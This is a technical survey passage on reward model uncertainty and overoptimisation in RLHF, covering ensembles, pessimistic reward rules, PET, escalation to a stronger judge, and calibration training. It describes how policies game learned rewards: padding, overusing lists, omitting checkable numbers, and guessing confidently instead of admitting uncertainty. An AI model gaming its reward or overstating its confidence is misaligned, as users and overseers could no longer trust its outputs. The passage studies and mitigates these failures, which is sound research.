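Each score gets an interval, such as the score plus or minus twice its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Scores of 1.4 ± 0.5 and −0.8 ± 0.5 give a confident prediction, while 1.4 ± 1.5 and −0.8 ± 1.5 do not. The confident true rate is the share of all comparisons where the prediction is confident and right, and the confident false rate is the share where it is confident and wrong. A ranking score combines them:

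score = confident true rate ÷ (accuracy + 0.2 × error rate) − confident false rate ÷ (error rate + 0.2 × accuracy)

Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and makes four confident errors. Its score is 0.40 ÷ 0.84 − 0.04 ÷ 0.36 = 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about everything would score 0.40, even though a fifth of its confident predictions are wrong, compared with about a tenth for the first model. The researchers partly guard against this by excluding settings with poor calibration on validation data before ranking the rest, but a high score still doesn't prove that a model gives a useful warning signal.

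The Bayesian head performed best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. With general-purpose Qwen3 models, the two methods that rely on frozen hidden states did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. Both improved greatly with the Skywork models, whose hidden states already reflected what people prefer. Much of this advantage may come from Skywork's training on 26 million extra comparisons, some of which may resemble the test data.

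Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. Their detailed results support a weaker claim, that confident errors became rarer as models grew, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while confident errors fall from 4% to 3% of all comparisons, the share of errors that are confident rises from 20% to 30%.

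RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. Its comparisons come from different sources than the training data, so the results include some ordinary distribution shift. They don't show whether uncertainty rises with distance from the training data, because the final results come from this one test set. None of the test responses came from a policy trained against the reward models being tested, because the researchers left out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation.

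### When every member makes the same mistake

Ensemble methods use agreement between models as a sign of reliability, which fails if the models share an error. In the earlier example, a reward model learned to give one point per 100 words, although extra words beyond 300 make a response worse. Five such models in an ensemble might learn values between 0.95 and 1.05 points per 100 words. They would score a 600-word response between 5.7 and 6.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, even though its true value is 0.

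Gleave and Irving suspected in 2022 that shared pretraining causes such errors. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model to judge summaries, and measured error against a reward model trained on all the human labels. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. But the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their actual error was at most 0.36, so disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Choosing the comparisons with the most disagreement for people to label also worked no better than choosing at random.

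To test this suspicion, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. Within each group of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

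The models' scores diverged when the researchers used them to select responses. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries, its own score for the chosen summary was 2.21 higher than for a single sample. The improvement was 1.96 when scored by reward models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by those with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore seem to share some errors, which an ensemble of them would not detect.

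The researchers next trained policies with PPO against single reward models and against ensembles of five. In one kind of ensemble, the members had different pretraining seeds; in the other, they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how a larger reward model scored the policies' summaries when the KL coefficient β fell from 0.03 to 0.01. The ensembles in the table use the average of their members' scores.

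| Reward model used in training | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | −0.46 → −1.78 | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.59 → 1.73 |
| Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds | −0.46 → −1.31 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 2.09 → 2.36 |
| Ensemble, pretraining seeds | −0.34 → −0.82 | 1.85 → 2.04 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty lowered quality in every case. At 770 million parameters, only the ensemble with different pretraining kept improving as the penalty weakened. At 3 billion, both ensembles beat the single model by a wide margin, and the choice of seed hardly mattered. The larger reward model used to judge quality had trained on the same comparisons, so it may have missed some shared errors. A separate judge, the language model PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles higher, but its scores showed more overoptimisation.

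Subtracting the standard deviation of the reward models' scores from their average made little difference compared with using the average alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors, which works without penalizing disagreement between them.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent five behaviours that policies developed during training. Assistants used lists in about half of their responses, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Policies trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, all members of the ensemble gave the behaviour high scores.

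Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness. Pretraining several language models takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one.

### Replies to the objection

Later theory supports the objection but also explains why ensembles still help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the true reward of the policy optimal for its average score approaches that of the policy optimal for the members' long-run average score. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. The policy approaches the ideal one if that long-run average is correct,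 but adding members does not remove any bias in it. Suppose each member's score has an error shared by all members and an independent error of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five members lowers the standard deviation of the total error from 1.41 to 1.10, but no number of members can lower it below 1.

Combining models from different developers might reduce the errors they share. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that evaluators can fail together even if they have different architectures or providers, so low disagreement shows consistency, not correctness. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade responses against written criteria, notes that an ensemble reduces individual judges' biases but keeps the ones they share. It also warns against discarding every response on which judges disagree, because one dissenting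 judge may have spotted a safety problem.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that measure distance from the preference data, as the Bayesian linear head does. Such a method could flag a format that no labeller saw, but probably not the tendency to answer in lists. The preference data already contained lists, so each new one is close to that data. The change was in how often the policy wrote lists, which an uncertainty estimate for a single response can't detect.

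Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest improving the labels instead. Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so a reward model can fit every comparison and still have large errors in its scores. Asking people how strongly they prefer a response would limit those errors directly, including errors shared by all members of an ensemble.

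## Penalising uncertain rewards during policy training

PPO maximises a single number for each response, so an uncertainty estimate has no effect unless it changes that number. Pessimism lowers a response's reward where the reward model is uncertain about it. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.4 ± 0.2 and the unfamiliar briefing with twelve headings scores 1.9 ± 3, subtracting each uncertainty leaves 1.2 and −1.1, so training favours the Ramaphosa answer.

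Erring on the low side is safer because overrating a bad response does more damage than underrating a good one. When the reward model underrates a good response, the policy loses one option among many, but optimisation finds an overrated bad response and makes the policy repeat it. The KL penalty is already a rough form of pessimism, but it penalises distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

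### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Coste and colleagues tried three rules with their ensembles. The first takes the mean of the members' scores, and the second takes the minimum. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance between members:

reward = mean − λ × variance

Suppose five members score two responses like this:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
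| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1 |

B has the higher mean score, and A has the higher minimum. Coste and colleagues calculate variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of members. This gives B a variance of 4 and A almost none, so the variance rule switches to A once λ exceeds 0.25. The switch is right if four members learned the same shortcut and wrong if the fifth is faulty, but we can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

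### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, derives all three rules from one effective reward:

effective reward = −β × log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the reward model's possible scores for the response, such as the five members' scores.

The derivation uses an imaginary adversary who wants the response to look bad. The adversary can replace the distribution of scores p with any other distribution q, but the change adds β × KL(q ‖ p) to the average score under q. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach. The algebra is the same as for the optimal policy with the sign of the reward reversed, so the adversary's best choice is p multiplied by exp(−r/β) and rescaled. For response B at β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the dissenting member from 20% to 97%. This lowers the average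 score to −0.87, and the KL term adds 1.45, so the effective reward is 0.58.

As β grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. In between, it expands into a series that begins with the mean minus variance ÷ 2β. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the series stops there, which gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The paper divides the squared deviations by one less than the number of members, so B's variance is 5 in this table:

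| β | B by the variance rule | B by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | −22 | −0.84 |

Response A scores about 2.0 in every row under both rules, so both rank B higher at β = 10 and A higher at the smaller values. But at β = 0.1 the variance rule puts B far below −1, the lowest of its five scores, and no weighting of those scores could give a value that low.

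The paper points out this flaw but still recommends the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the shape of a distribution well. With five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. That is a reason to distrust any fine adjustment, but it hardly justifies accepting −22. The exact formula can't exceed the minimum by more than β × log(number of members), which is 0.16 for five members at β = 0.1. At the values of β that developers usually choose, the formula therefore gives almost the same result as taking the minimum.

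The theoretical value of λ is also much larger than the one used in practice. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with λ = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01, but the formula gives λ = 50 for that coefficient. The theory allows the adversary's coefficient to differ from the policy's, but to give λ = 0.1 it would have to be 500 times as large.

Uncertainty alone doesn't require pessimism. The same paper gives a Bayesian derivation that treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages over the possible scores. The result is +β × log E[exp(r/β)], which raises B's score from 3.0 to 3.78 at β = 1. The argument for lowering the score depends on the expectation that optimisation will exploit errors.

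### Ensembles under PPO

To test their rules, Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on these noisy labels, and trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against them for 3,000 PPO steps.

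Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation required a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), and the policy ended with a clearly lower gold reward. The two rules were therefore most useful for allowing a weaker KL penalty.

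In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over single reward models trained on the same noisy labels. Of the three, only the mean led to overoptimisation. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation improved little on averaging alone. Their reward models were much larger and they did not add label noise, which may explain the difference.

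Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. On noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. They take this as a sign that the penalty prevents the policy from exploiting individual members. However, some of this difference is to be expected, because the variance rule rewards the policy for keeping the variance low. A policy can do that by finding errors that all five members share, so the gold reward is better evidence of whether the penalty works.

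### One worst case for the whole policy

These rules assume the worst about each response separately, and the worst cases can contradict one another. Suppose a reward model is uncertain whether people like formal language, so each extra degree of formality could be worth anything from −1 to +1 points. Half of a policy's responses are one degree more formal than a set of reference responses, and half are one degree less formal. Penalising each response separately takes one point off all of them, which assumes that formality is worth −1 in the formal responses and +1 in the informal ones. But whatever formality is actually worth, one half gains what the other half loses, so the policy's average reward doesn't change.

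Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore look for the one plausible setting of the reward model's last layer that is worst for the policy as a whole. Their penalty is

penalty = b × √(gᵀH⁻¹g)

where g is the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The matrix H measures how well the training data cover each direction, much as in the Bayesian linear head, and b sets how far the last layer's weights might be wrong. In the formality example, g is zero in the uncertain direction, so there is no penalty. The researchers prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response. But, like an ensemble of heads, the method covers only errors in the last layer.

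They trained reward models on human preferences for chatbot responses and for summaries, and had GPT-4 and human labellers judge the resulting policies. Each cell shows the adversarial method's win, tie and loss percentages.

| Opponent | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, separate penalties | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
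| Three-member ensemble, separate penalties | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Adversarial method without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

The method beat everything it was compared with, but on summaries much of its advantage came from the high-quality reference responses. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO had them too.

### Uncertain scores in GRPO

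GRPO needs a different correction because it rescales the scores within each group of responses. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful response scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one an advantage of +1.66.

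Their formula shrinks the advantages of uncertain responses:

advantage = [S ÷ (S + noise)] × (score − group average) ÷ √S

Each response's noise is a variance calculated from the width of its conformal interval. S is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise, so it estimates how much the responses really differ.

Suppose the noise is 100 for the padded response and 1 for every other response. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise about 26, which leaves an S of about 18. The padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the group average still includes the padded response's score of 20 and the formula now divides by a smaller number. Also giving uncertain scores less weight in the average would make the useful response's advantage positive.

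If the average noise exceeds the group's variance, S is close to zero and none of the four responses has much effect on training. One very uncertain response can raise the average enough to cause this. Pan and colleagues leave policy training to future work, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

### Keeping to familiar text

Disagreement between reward models is an indirect sign that a response is unfamiliar. Two other methods test for familiarity more directly.

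In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token that this prediction rules out. To test the idea, they paired each response that policies generated during RLHF with one from the initial policy. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses, but only 58.1% of those with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

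Dai and colleagues set the value network's target to the lowest possible value as soon as an unsupported token appears. The token then gets a negative advantage, so PPO makes it less likely. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training, whereas an ensemble's penalty can also change the ranking of familiar responses. They prove that an idealised version of the method steadily improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

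In the experiments, Alpaca-7B was trained against reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model measured the quality of its responses. The gold reward kept rising with the new method, while most alternatives overoptimised, including four-member ensembles that used the minimum or variance rule. The new method also avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty did.

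A test of single tokens would probably catch an answer with cat emojis at the first emoji, but it can miss an overlong answer because every next word may be plausible. Unfamiliar prompts are another difficulty, because the reward model may be unable to judge any response to them, as Dai and colleagues note.

The second method, from Yu, Wu and Block's *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), applies to best-of-n sampling. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal states on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward before selecting a response. Exploration research uses the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty.

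Llama-3.2-3B answered problems from GSM8K, from the harder mathematics set MATH-500, and from BIG-Bench Hard, which covers varied reasoning tasks. The small network was trained only on GSM8K responses. Each cell gives accuracy at the best number of samples, then accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
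| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best. That result reflects the reward model, which came from OpenAssistant, as much as the penalty.

The penalty also seems to work partly as a check on format. For a problem about laundry, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Versions of the network that reproduced the internal states most closely gave lower final accuracy, because they also learned to reproduce those of unusual responses well.

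### Pessimism in place of a KL penalty

A reward model can also learn to be pessimistic, so that PPO needs no separate uncertainty estimate. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, take an ordinary reward model and train it further with a method they call PET. For each prompt, the supervised policy writes 64 responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Training then minimises

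loss = r(highest of 64) − r(reference response) + w × preference loss

The first two terms lower the winner's score relative to an ordinary response from the reference policy. The preference loss, which has a weight w of 10, keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. A response can therefore keep a high score only if the comparisons support it, so the score falls for a format that the reward model overrates and no labeller saw.

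The researchers then used PPO to train a one-billion-parameter policy that summarises Reddit posts. The table shows how often a larger language model chose the policy's summaries over human ones, with the final KL divergence in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

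Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table, 40.8%. This is good evidence that a policy can move far from the reference without losing quality. But ordinary PPO with the penalty scored 40.2%, so on this task PET replaced the KL penalty without improving much on it.

The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The true reward was known for this task because the model that judged the tone had also supplied the preference labels. PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

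The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, adds that PET removed most of the reward model's bias towards long responses. PET can correct this bias because the responses that an ordinary reward model scores highest out of 64 tend to be long, and training lowers their scores.

### Asking a stronger judge

Penalising uncertain rewards discourages unfamiliar responses even when they are good. Another option is to consult a judge that can distinguish good unfamiliar responses from bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan, recommends that an AI judge that is inexpensive to run seek further guidance when it is unsure, which requires its uncertainty to be well calibrated.

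*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts this into practice with a reward model that reads two responses together and estimates the gap between their scores. This avoids the arbitrary offsets of single scores. If the model's uncertainty about a pair is above a threshold, the software sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The uncertainty measures how far the pair is from the training comparisons. It leaves out how close the decision is, because a stronger judge can't resolve a real difference of opinion.

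The reward model was trained on only 6,766 comparisons. On RM-Bench, it ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly alone, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked 88.1% correctly. When DeepSeek-R1 ranked the most uncertain 27% of pairs, accuracy rose to 76.6%, compared with 73.5% when it ranked the same number of random pairs. The uncertainty estimate therefore identified pairs on which using DeepSeek-R1 improved accuracy more than average. Sending pairs to DeepSeek-R1 slows evaluation, though. RewardBench took 107 seconds with the reward model alone, 245 seconds with 9% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, and 1,113 seconds with all of them sent.

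The researchers also trained policies this way, using groups of four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. These differences are small and may be due to chance. Two of the three policies trained with the judge deciding random pairs did worse than the policy trained without the judge, even though the judge was much more accurate than the reward model.

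The judge's verdicts also enter training as near-certain preferences. A 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, so pairs with uncertain reward-model scores can end up with some of the widest gaps in the batch. If the judge favours firm wording, as many language models do, the policy will learn that preference strongly.

### Lost novelty and shared errors

The most common objection to pessimism is that it discards good new responses along with bad ones. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum rule is so conservative that it can lower performance. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier best-of-n method for keeping the selected responses so close to the original distribution that it rules out better ones that are only slightly unusual. PET's results suggest that combining two forms of caution can also be excessive, since the pessimistic reward model did worse with a KL penalty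 than without one.

New labels can reduce this drawback. A response with a high score and high uncertainty is worth showing to people, whose judgments can either confirm the score or be used to lower it. The study with DeepSeek-R1 suggests sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. Pessimism then delays a new kind of response until someone has judged it, instead of ruling it out permanently.

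Errors that all members share are harder to deal with. The earlier 600-word response, which was worth 0 but scored about 6 with all five reward models, still gets 5.7 under the minimum rule and 5.97 under the variance rule with λ = 0.5. Dai and colleagues blame such errors for the failure of the ensembles in their experiments.

Precautions taken in one stage of training also may not carry over to the next. A developer might run DPO with a large β to keep the policy close to the reference, then train it online against a learned reward model with nothing to preserve that closeness. The second stage may even be more vulnerable to reward model error if the first leaves the policy with little variety in its responses. When all the responses in a group are nearly the same, the differences between their scores may be mostly reward model error, and GRPO enlarges those differences by dividing by the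 group's standard deviation.

### Effect on the policy's confidence

None of these studies measures the policy's calibration. They report gold rewards, win rates, accuracy and KL divergence, so they can't show whether pessimism makes a policy less overconfident.

The formula for the optimal policy gives no general reason to expect pessimism to make the policy less certain. Pessimism changes the scores, but training still divides the gap between them by β. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability and β is 0.1. Under the mean rule, B scores 1.0 higher than A, so the optimal policy chooses B more than 99.99% of the time. Under the exact pessimistic formula, A scores 2.8 higher than B, so the policy favours A with even greater certainty.

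In other cases pessimism makes the policy less certain. If a familiar response scores 2.0 and an unfamiliar one scores 3.0 before a penalty of 0.9, the penalty shrinks the gap from 1.0 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then gives the unfamiliar response a probability of 73% instead of more than 99.99%. Pessimism could also improve calibration without changing confidence, if it led the policy to choose correct answers more often.

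## Training or adjusting the policy to be calibrated

Pessimism changes which responses earn high rewards, but it does not make a policy's confidence match its accuracy. Other methods adjust that confidence directly, either by changing the reward used in training or by correcting the policy after preference training. Many of them work well on questions like those used to fit them, but results on unfamiliar questions are mixed.

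### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A policy with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average however small the chance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing hard exam questions and argue that models keep producing plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty.

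Charging for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × c on average. That is positive only if p exceeds c ÷ (1 + c). Setting the cost at t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. For t = 0.75 the cost is 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average points for answering |
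|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 90% | +0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, rather than add new tests for hallucination. One more test would do little if the established ones still rewarded guessing.

A developer could also use this scoring as a training reward, but it would teach the policy only when to answer. The policy would answer whether it was 76% or 99% sure, and the user couldn't tell which. Different users also need different thresholds.

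### Rewarding the true probability

A policy that states a number gives the user more to go on, provided that the reward favours the right number. Suppose it states a confidence of q in an answer that is right with probability p. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average it equals

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

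The last term doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.24, stating 90% gives 0.33 and stating 100% gives 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The adjustment in PPO-C lacks it, which is why that method favours extreme confidence.

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, though. A policy could answer "Nelson Mandela" to the question about South Africa's president, state a confidence of 0%, and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness:

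reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score

With the best choice of q, the average reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p². If Ramaphosa has a 60% chance of being right and Zuma 40%, the average reward is 0.36 for answering Ramaphosa, 0.16 for Zuma and 0 for Mandela. The policy therefore gets the highest average reward by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability that it is right.

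Some proper rules cannot replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score, for example, is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it has no lower limit. Adding it to the reward for correctness gives the Ramaphosa answer an average of −0.07, so the policy would do better with "Mandela, 0%".

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the policy often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

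| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the policy's ECE on HotpotQA equaled its error rate of 37%, and its AUROC was 0.50. It seems to have stated a confidence of about 100% for nearly every answer. The combined reward almost eliminated this overconfidence on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets, it roughly halved ECE compared with no training, but the remaining ECE was seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

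Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. A short round of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty reduced these to 0.08 and 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar sets to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

Another of their tests detects overconfidence without an answer key. The researchers sampled many answers to the same question and added up the average confidence the policy gave to each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but rose above it on unfamiliar questions.

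The logarithmic score is safe if training can't change the answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had Llama-3-8B answer TriviaQA questions first, then used PPO to train only the tokens that state its confidence from 0 to 10. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, and the trained policy transferred unevenly to two sets it had not seen:

| Test questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
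| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

On CommonsenseQA the policy became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration didn't improve. Its accuracy was 71.6% and its calibration error was 29.3%. If it had been overconfident in every bin, its average confidence would have been the sum of the two, which is more than 100%. It must therefore have been underconfident in some bins, so a policy that learns to doubt its answers on trivia can doubt them too much on easier questions.

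A classifier that read the policy's hidden states did slightly better on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019, but much worse on MedQA (0.210) and CommonsenseQA (0.482). PPO-M and PPO-C, which rely on preferences instead of known answers, left ECE on TriviaQA at 0.326 and 0.361.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward for accuracy and calibration produces conflicting updates. If a policy is overconfident but more confident in its correct answers than its incorrect ones, an update that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, while an update that improves calibration lowers it. The proof by Damani and colleagues doesn't rule out this conflict, because it concerns the best possible policy and not the training steps that lead to it.

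Their method, DCPO, bases the advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens only on correctness, and the advantage for the tokens that state the confidence only on calibration. The share of right answers in each GRPO group estimates p. The target for each stated confidence is a weighted average of this share and the answer's own correctness. With equal weights and six right answers out of eight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

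The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged results over five sets of competition and textbook problems. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. The combined reward reached 56.5% and 0.139, and ordinary GRPO, with the model asked to state its confidence, reached 57.4% and 0.372. The separation therefore mainly protects accuracy. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

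The theory behind DCPO assumes a proper scoring rule, but its reward uses the plain distance between confidence and target, which is not proper for this mixed target. If the policy in the example can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it minimises the average distance by always stating 87.5%, although only 75% of its answers are right. DCPO still worked well in tests, but these used mathematics problems after training on mathematics, and programming problems after training on programming, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

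### Prompts without an answer key

All these rewards depend on knowing whether an answer is right, and many RLHF prompts have no answer key. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model or a reward model could judge the answers instead. The policy would then learn to state the probability that the judge accepts its answer. If 60% of its answers are right and the judge accepts 80%, the reward is highest for a stated confidence of 80%. If the judge were more likely to accept answers because they were worded firmly, training would make the policy overconfident again.

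A long reply also makes many claims, and a single confidence score can't show which of them are doubtful. Training the policy to calibrate that score doesn't necessarily change the tone of the reply.

### Limiting the margin in DPO

Methods that work on preference data avoid the need for an answer key. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between a chosen and a rejected response widens. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on this margin. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it no longer affects training. The ceiling is

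3.8 × exp(−entropy ÷ log of the vocabulary size)

where the entropy is that of the reference policy. The aim is to stop earlier when the reference policy is unsure, but the effect is slight. Qwen3-8B has an entropy of 1.65, which the paper calls high, and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and its ceiling is still about 3.3.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B, using the same 22,267 factual questions as in their other tests:

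| Passes through the data | Accuracy | Confident errors | Change from ordinary DPO | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,591 | −2.4% | 0.279 |
| 2 | 47.6% | 1,605 | −8.0% | 0.285 |
| 5 | 47.5% | 1,610 | −21.3% | 0.298 |
| 8 | 47.6% | 1,559 | −35.3% | 0.332 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 1,480 | −30.7% | 0.363 |

The paper's headline reduction of 35.3% was measured after eight passes, far more than is normal. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4% for this model and at most 10.8% for three other starting points. On Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO hadn't widened the margins much, the method made almost no difference.

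ECE also kept rising. If both versions were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence after ten passes was the same, about 84%, and the bounded version's lower ECE came entirely from its higher accuracy. The ceiling may have failed to lower confidence because it applies to the margin after multiplication by β. At β = 0.1, a ceiling of 3.8 still lets the policy shift its log odds by 38, which is enough for near certainty. The method seems better at preventing damage from excessive training than at reducing overconfidence.

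Changing how the model is used without changing its weights helped even less. Huang and colleagues tried five such fixes on a tuned Llama-3-8B. Instructing the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of its confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. Among the fixes that kept at least 97% of correct answers, the best removed 8.3% of confident errors.

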